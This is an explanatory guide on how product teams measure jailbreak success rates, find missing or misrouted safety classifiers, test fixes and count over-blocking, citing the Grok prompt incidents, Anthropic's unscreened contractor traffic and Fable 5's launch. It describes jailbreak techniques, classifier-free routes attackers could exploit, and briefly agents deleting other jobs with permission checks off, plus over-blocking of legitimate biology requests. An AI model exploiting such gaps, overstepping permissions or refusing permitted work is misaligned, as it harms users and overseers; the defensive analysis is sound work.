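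A rule's position within a long text may also matter. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that language models used facts near the beginning or end of a long input better than facts in the middle. The study tested question answering, not refusals, so it is only a reason to check whether position affects refusals too. A more definite danger is software that trims old text from long conversations and also cuts the system prompt. This would help gradual escalation attacks most, because they take many turns.

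To measure the effect of a prompt edit, the team can replay its stored attacks with only the prompt changed. Any rewording will alter some answers, so it helps to also test a harmless edit, such as rephrasing the line that describes the company. If the harmless edit changes the results as much as the suspected one does, the suspected line probably has no special importance.

### The two Grok incidents

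xAI's chatbot Grok misbehaved publicly twice in 2025 because of changes to its instructions. These incidents are evidence about prompt changes, not about jailbreaks, since most of the people who received the bad answers were not trying to defeat any safeguard.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The next day, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from editing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

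An investigator who looked only at approved releases would not have found that edit. The symptom was easy to see because Grok posts in public and its answers were plainly off topic. But if someone had deleted a line about refusing certain requests, ordinary users might not have noticed.

The second incident began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when an update to other code brought back the old instructions described earlier. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI switched off its replies on X the following afternoon. xAI blamed three lines in the instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

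According to xAI, those three lines led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. None of the lines mentions safety or refusals, so a reviewer who searched the prompt for missing safety rules would have found nothing wrong. xAI published no figures from its ablation tests, so outsiders can't tell whether one line alone would have been enough to cause the behavior.

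### What a missing classifier lets through

Xin and colleagues' study of jailbreaks across the whole chain, from input filter to judge, best shows how much classifiers add to a model's own refusals. Nearly all the jailbreak techniques they tested could get past a model's training, but at least one safety filter could detect them. They conclude that earlier research, which usually tested models alone, probably overestimated how well these attacks work in practice.

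That result makes a typical product look a little safer than it is. The study counts an attack as detectable if any of several filters finds it, but a typical product runs only one or two. The attacks were also designed to defeat the model's training, and an attacker who knows about a filter can try to evade that too. Even so, a filter can be almost the only thing stopping an attack, as OpenAI's filter was for the attack that nearly always beat Mistral-7B. If a routing fault removed that filter, the attack's success rate could rise from almost zero to almost 100% with no change to the model.

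The size of the jump depends on how good the missing classifier was. If it stopped a share c of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, then losing it multiplies the success rate by:

1 ÷ (1 − c)

In the invented product's replay, the output classifier stopped about half of such attacks, so losing it roughly doubled the rate. Losing a classifier that stopped 90% of them would multiply the rate by 10, and losing one that stopped 99% would multiply it by 100.

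When a classifier is very good, the jailbreak success rate can rise sharply even if only a little traffic skips it. If the classifier stops 99% of attempts, letting 1% bypass it would roughly double the overall rate. Attackers who noticed would then move to the unprotected route, raising the rate further.

Two classifiers that catch the same attacks give less protection than they seem to. Suppose an input and an output classifier each catch 80 of 100 attacks that would succeed without classifiers. If their misses are unrelated, only about four attacks get past both, and losing either classifier raises that to 20. If they catch the same 80 attacks, 20 get through with either one classifier or both. A fault could then disable one without raising the success rate, and the team would discover the loss only when the other failed too.

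A developer may also loosen a classifier on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company revised the rules for what its biology classifier should allow, retrained it on new data and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research content. The new classifier blocks far fewer harmless biology requests. After a change like this, a judge that still applies the old rules will count some permitted answers as successful jailbreaks, so the rate will rise even though the classifier works as intended. The team needs to update the judge and rescore the earlier weeks under the new policy.

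### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

The largest publicly known case of a missing classifier was at Anthropic, which disclosed it on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026). In May 2025, the company began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

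The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. According to The Next Web, it turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached the reviewers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that a later review was possible because the transcripts survived.

Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people behind the 133 million unscreened exchanges, and Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors vetted people inadequately. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. Anthropic also writes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example attacking models to test them (red-teaming).

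For the review, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The results were as follows:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 of the unexplained transcripts and a random 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found a few conversations that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It reasoned that a person would need sustained help over weeks to make real progress towards a biological weapon.

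This is fairly reassuring, but the review has weaknesses. If an attacker had joined a vendor as a red-teamer, their transcripts would be among the 378 that Anthropic attributed to red-teaming. Staff read only a random 30 of those and found no clear misuse, but there could still be as many as 35 cases among the 378. The review also depends on how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 missed. If Sonnet 5 considered each message separately, it could have missed requests spread over several harmless-looking turns.

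The argument from short conversations is also open to dispute. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that a would-be attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single exchange could solve. On that view, the content of the flagged conversations matters more than their length.

Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, the company had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the human feedback platforms. It now says the risk in February was low, one step higher. thezvi agrees that other undiscovered gaps are the main worry, and adds that someone who claims to have got round a classifier may well have found a route where it doesn't run, with no need for a jailbreak.

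### Why such a fault produces no spike

A monitoring team watching for a sudden rise would have missed Anthropic's gap because the classifiers had never run on the human feedback platforms, so there was no better-protected period to compare with. The flag had also stopped the record-keeping needed to calculate a rate. And because Anthropic had not counted the platforms as a source of risk, nobody had a particular reason to look at them.

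The invented product's team was luckier, since the new API route skipped the output classifier but still logged its traffic. If the route had also stopped logging, the second week's dashboard would have shown little more than the app's 14,000 attempts and 140 judged successes, because nearly all API customers had moved to the new route. All 140 would have been false positives. The reported success rate would have fallen from 1.5% to 1.0%, even though attackers got forbidden help at least 607 times that week.

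Reading too small a sample of conversations can hide a problem almost as well as missing logs. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in a type of traffic of which its monitor read only 0.2%. Those incidents involved models acting on their own, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. If 100 conversations on a route are successful jailbreaks and a team reads a random 0.2% of all conversations on that route, it has an 82% chance of seeing none of the jailbreaks.

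The same disclosure describes other faults that Anthropic discovered by accident or through outsiders. Contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained an API key that gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. In another case, an employee's AI agents ran on a sensitive computing cluster with no monitoring and permission checks turned off. Anthropic noticed only because one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs, according to ai.rud.is.

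One filter stayed misconfigured even longer. Anthropic had meant it to keep certain transcripts of models behaving deceptively out of its training data. According to thezvi, it had failed for several generations of models before staff found the problem while investigating a recent model's behaviour.

A team can look for such faults by checking that the number of classifier scores on each route matches the number of requests that should have been scored. A long run without any blocks is also suspicious. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses about 0.05% of production traffic, and at that rate 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 refusals. Contractors' conversations differ from ordinary traffic, so the true figure could have been much higher or lower, but zero would have been very hard to explain.

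These counts have to come from a system that the suspect setting can't switch off. If the same flag controls the classifier, its log and the count of missing scores, switching it off disables all three. A separate program could avoid this problem by regularly sending a harmless test phrase down every route, including internal and contractor routes, and checking that the classifier blocks it.

The team also needs to keep transcripts long enough to investigate a gap discovered late. Anthropic could review all eleven months because it still had the conversations. A company that kept customer data for only 30 days and found a similar gap after eleven months could examine only about the last 9% of it.

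Preventing the fault is better still. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A comparable control for a customer-facing product would limit any classifier exemption to named accounts and make it expire after a set time. A flag left on by mistake would then have stopped working within days or weeks, even if nobody had noticed it.

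## How does a team know that the fix worked?

The invented product lost protection because requests on its new API route skipped the output classifier. Switching the classifier on for that route should restore most of that protection, and the team can check by replaying its stored attacks. If the cause is a new bypass, the team needs a new defence and has to test it on versions of the attack that were not used to develop the defence.

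### Replaying attacks on the repaired product

An engineer first sends the harmless test phrase through the new route again and confirms that requests there now have output-classifier scores. The team also checks that its stricter interim setting is off, because that setting could itself reduce the number of successful attacks. It then replays the 1,000 stored attacks. Suppose 32 succeed, as in the earlier test of this configuration, compared with 67 before the repair and 28 on the old product.

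A difference of four is too small to distinguish from chance, but that doesn't prove the protection is fully restored. If the two counts are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 7.6. The repaired product could plausibly let through up to 19 more of every 1,000 attacks than the old one, which is nearly half the original increase of 39. Ten replays of each configuration would lower that limit to about 9. Before it sees the results, the team should decide how large a loss it will accept.

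The dashboard won't return to 1.5% even if the repair is complete, because the API now gets 10,000 attempts a week instead of 4,000. At a real success rate of about 2.9% (the 2.5% baseline multiplied by 32/28, the ratio from the replay), those attempts would produce about 289 real successes. The judge would add about 237 false ones, and the dashboard would show about 2.2%. A manager expecting 1.5% might wrongly conclude that the repair had failed.

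### Testing a new defence on unseen variants

Suppose the cause had been a new bypass, with hundreds of successes from one exploit. Blocking the exact prompts in the log would stop all of them but do little against someone who changes the wording.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defence could learn to block a whole attack technique from very few examples. The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six attack strategies, including ciphers, gradual escalation and requests hidden inside other tasks. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, keeping the style of the example but changing the harmful request. The researchers trained an input classifier on these variants and on harmless conversations, and set its threshold so that it refused about as many harmless requests as before.

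The classifier was tested on new harmful requests. Attacks of the same kind as the examples succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Attacks that altered the strategy, for instance by using a different cipher, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. These figures are averages over three models that are now old.

Without the generated variants, the classifier let through about 12% of attacks across both tests, and with them about 1.3%. Text-matching rules also did well on similar attacks, cutting the success rate more than 15-fold, but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones. A team that tested only similar attacks could easily have chosen the rules without seeing this weakness.

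Peng and colleagues chose the alterations themselves, so their test doesn't show what attackers would do after encountering the new classifier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test closer to the conditions of a live product. The company took about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system and split them by date. It trained a new classifier on variants of the first half and tested it on the second half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although putting it into production could take days. The people who wrote the later prompts had not faced the new classifier either, so their attacks were not adapted to it.

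By 2026, Sangfor was using a similar method on live traffic. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, the system generated training examples, retrained the classifier and closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months. Each of the six threats studied in detail took 16 to 24 hours. The researchers tested each repair on production traffic kept out of training. For the three jailbreak techniques, they also built a second test from a published attack of the same type.

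For requests disguised in mathematical notation, the final version of the classifier had an F1 score of 97.0 on Sangfor's own traffic and 92.4 on the published attack. F1 combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The second score is probably the better guide to how the fix will perform against outside attackers. The only threat the system failed to stop used a language with little training data, and the models writing the examples were weak in that language. A classifier can't learn much about an attack from generated examples if the generator can't imitate the attack.

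The figure of over 99% that Anthropic published for Fable 5's repaired classifier covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report. It is good evidence that the reported hole is closed, but weak evidence that the classifier blocks variations on the technique. Plain harmful requests are also a poor substitute for testing those variations. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that blocked 72% of plain unsafe prompts but did substantially worse when the same requests came inside jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

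### What a test with no successes can rule out

If a new defence stops every variant in a test, its true failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of n test jailbreak attempts succeed, the team can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand attempts without a success therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%. At that rate, a product that faces 10,000 attempts a week would still see about 30 succeed. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

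The attempts also have to be independent. Sending one prompt a thousand times tests only that prompt. With the design effect of 4.9 used earlier, 1,000 attempts count as only about 204 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. A judge that misses a tenth of real successes would also raise the 0.3% limit, to about 0.33%.

The limit applies only to attackers like those in the test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that people in a paid testing programme sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of Anthropic's system. None of them found a jailbreak that answered all eight test questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert testers outside the programme did find such jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

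Two defences are also hard to compare when successful attacks are rare. In the same work, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to an older system and 2 in 226,000 to its replacement. The replacement's rate is less than half the older system's, but a split at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the two systems were equally weak and the finds were independent.

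### Why a falling live rate proves little

After a fix, as after a rollback, the live success rate can fall even if the fix did not work, because attackers have left or lost their accounts. For example, the absence of jailbreaks while Fable 5 was offline in June 2026 was no evidence about its classifiers.

The jailbreak success rate can also stay high after a fix works, because people who lose one exploit often try another. For example, role-play successes might rise in the same week that a new classifier stops an encoding trick. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a defence adapts may design attacks around it.

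Counting both attempts and successes for the technique the fix targets gives much better evidence than counting successes alone. Suppose attackers had been making 1,000 attempts a week with a new exploit and succeeding in 366. If they make another 1,000 after the repair and succeed in 10, the defence is clearly working. If they make only 10 attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Accounts that keep sending their old prompts are especially useful because the team can compare how the product responds to the same prompts before and after the repair.

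### Measuring the harmless requests a fix blocks

A classifier that blocked everything would pass every test described so far. The team therefore also has to estimate how many legitimate requests the fix will block, preferably before the fix takes effect.

One method is shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores live traffic but can't block it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 0.05% refusal rate measured this way, compared with 0.38% reported for the previous generation. On ten million requests, those rates would produce 5,000 and 38,000 refusals.

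A candidate fix would be right to block some requests, so people have to read a sample of the blocked requests to estimate how many are legitimate. Suppose the fix would block 600 of a million API requests, and reviewers find that 170 of 200 randomly chosen blocked requests are legitimate. The fix would then wrongly block about 510 requests per million.

An average can hide a large rise in wrongful blocks for one group of users. When Anthropic trained its classifier on the older red-teaming prompts, wrongful blocks on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that adding more harmless biology examples to the training data would probably help. Peng and colleagues saw only a small rise in refusals, but they measured it on the same public collection of chats that supplied their harmless training examples, so the rise could be larger on other traffic.

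The team therefore needs a second test set of legitimate requests that resemble the attacks. Anthropic's published list of work that its cybersecurity classifiers are not meant to block includes debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware and teaching security. A product team could collect real requests of each kind and run them before every classifier update.

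Sangfor's results show why both kinds of error matter. For two of its threats, the share of requests that the classifier blocked changed as follows:

| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling, original classifier | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Gambling, retrained | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play, original classifier | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role-play, retrained | 97.7% | 1.7% |

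The original classifier caught nearly all harmful role-play, but it also blocked two-thirds of the harmless role-play. Training on harmless requests in the same style cut that share to 1.7%. Even that rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one role-play request in a thousand were an attack, the retrained classifier would block about 17 harmless requests for each attack it stopped.

### Over-blocking at Fable 5's launch

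When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and when they did, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. Within a day, users were complaining that very ordinary messages triggered the safeguards. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on the first turn of nearly every session on the account of Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, including one in which he had typed only "hello!".

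Both accounts can be true, because an average below 5% can include a few users who trigger the classifier almost every time. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory and any files, so text the user didn't type can cause a block. That might explain some of the "hello" cases, although Famulare wrote that his involved no file or tool content.

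*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, sent Fable 5 fifteen exam questions in each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions: all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security, and Opus 4.8 answered every question. Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics together account for 45 questions with no blocks. By the rule of three, that rules out only block rates above about 7%, so the test was too small to detect an occasional block on an everyday message.

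The biology result was mostly deliberate. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, whereas its launch statement had said "most requests." After the retraining described earlier, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. The announcement doesn't include a matching figure for harmful requests that the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened protection.

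As of September 2026, Anthropic's help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. But the Fable models still hand off a large fraction of requests in virology, toxicology and drug design, and the company doesn't recommend them for professional biology. Since it blocks that work on purpose, it might not count a researcher who is turned away as a false positive. A product team should count legitimate users blocked by policy separately from those blocked by mistake, because a better classifier will reduce only the second number.

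Over-blocking can be hard to detect. At launch, one Fable 5 safeguard limited help with developing frontier AI models without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Automatic switching to another model can also hide over-blocking from quality measurements. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of independent comparisons when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures.

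### What to keep after the repair

The team should add the successful attacks from the incident to the stored attack set, with each attack's technique, date and confirmed outcome. It should keep some of them out of future training data, because a classifier will usually stop an attack it was trained on, even if it hasn't learned to recognize the technique.

The stored set then becomes a release test that every new version has to pass. Sangfor deploys a retrained classifier only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The second condition compares each version with the one before it, so three releases that each lost 4 points would all meet it, despite a total loss of 12 points. Sangfor's published scores show no such decline, but also comparing each release with a fixed older version would guard against it. The test also needs a limit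 on how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

A release test of the invented product would have caught the missing classifier only if it had sent the attacks through the new API route, rather than through the old route or straight to the model. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) notes that teams have to repeat their evaluations for every new combination of model, system prompt and context. It proposes predicting how vulnerable a new model is to jailbreaks from its answers to a small set of questions, which could help a team choose which combinations to test first.

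The team also turns the route-by-route check for missing classifier scores into a permanent alarm. An alarm that fires when more than 0.1% of a route's requests lack an output score for ten minutes would have gone off soon after the new route opened. A stricter design returns an error instead of an answer when the score is missing. Anthropic also distinguishes between these two outcomes in its 2025 safeguards report. If its output classifiers fail and the model keeps answering harmful requests, the company treats this as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available.

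Finally, the team has to find out what the product disclosed while the classifier was missing. It can run the restored classifier over every stored answer from the new route, including conversations that the detector never marked as attacks, and have people read whatever the classifier would have blocked. The Next Web reports that Anthropic used a language model to do a similar review of its unscreened contractor traffic. The replay suggests that the classifier would have stopped about half of the 607 confirmed successes, but the team should review all of them, starting with the most severe, because the harm doesn't depend on which layer failed. If an answer revealed an unpatched flaw in someone's software, warning the maintainers quickly may still prevent an attack.
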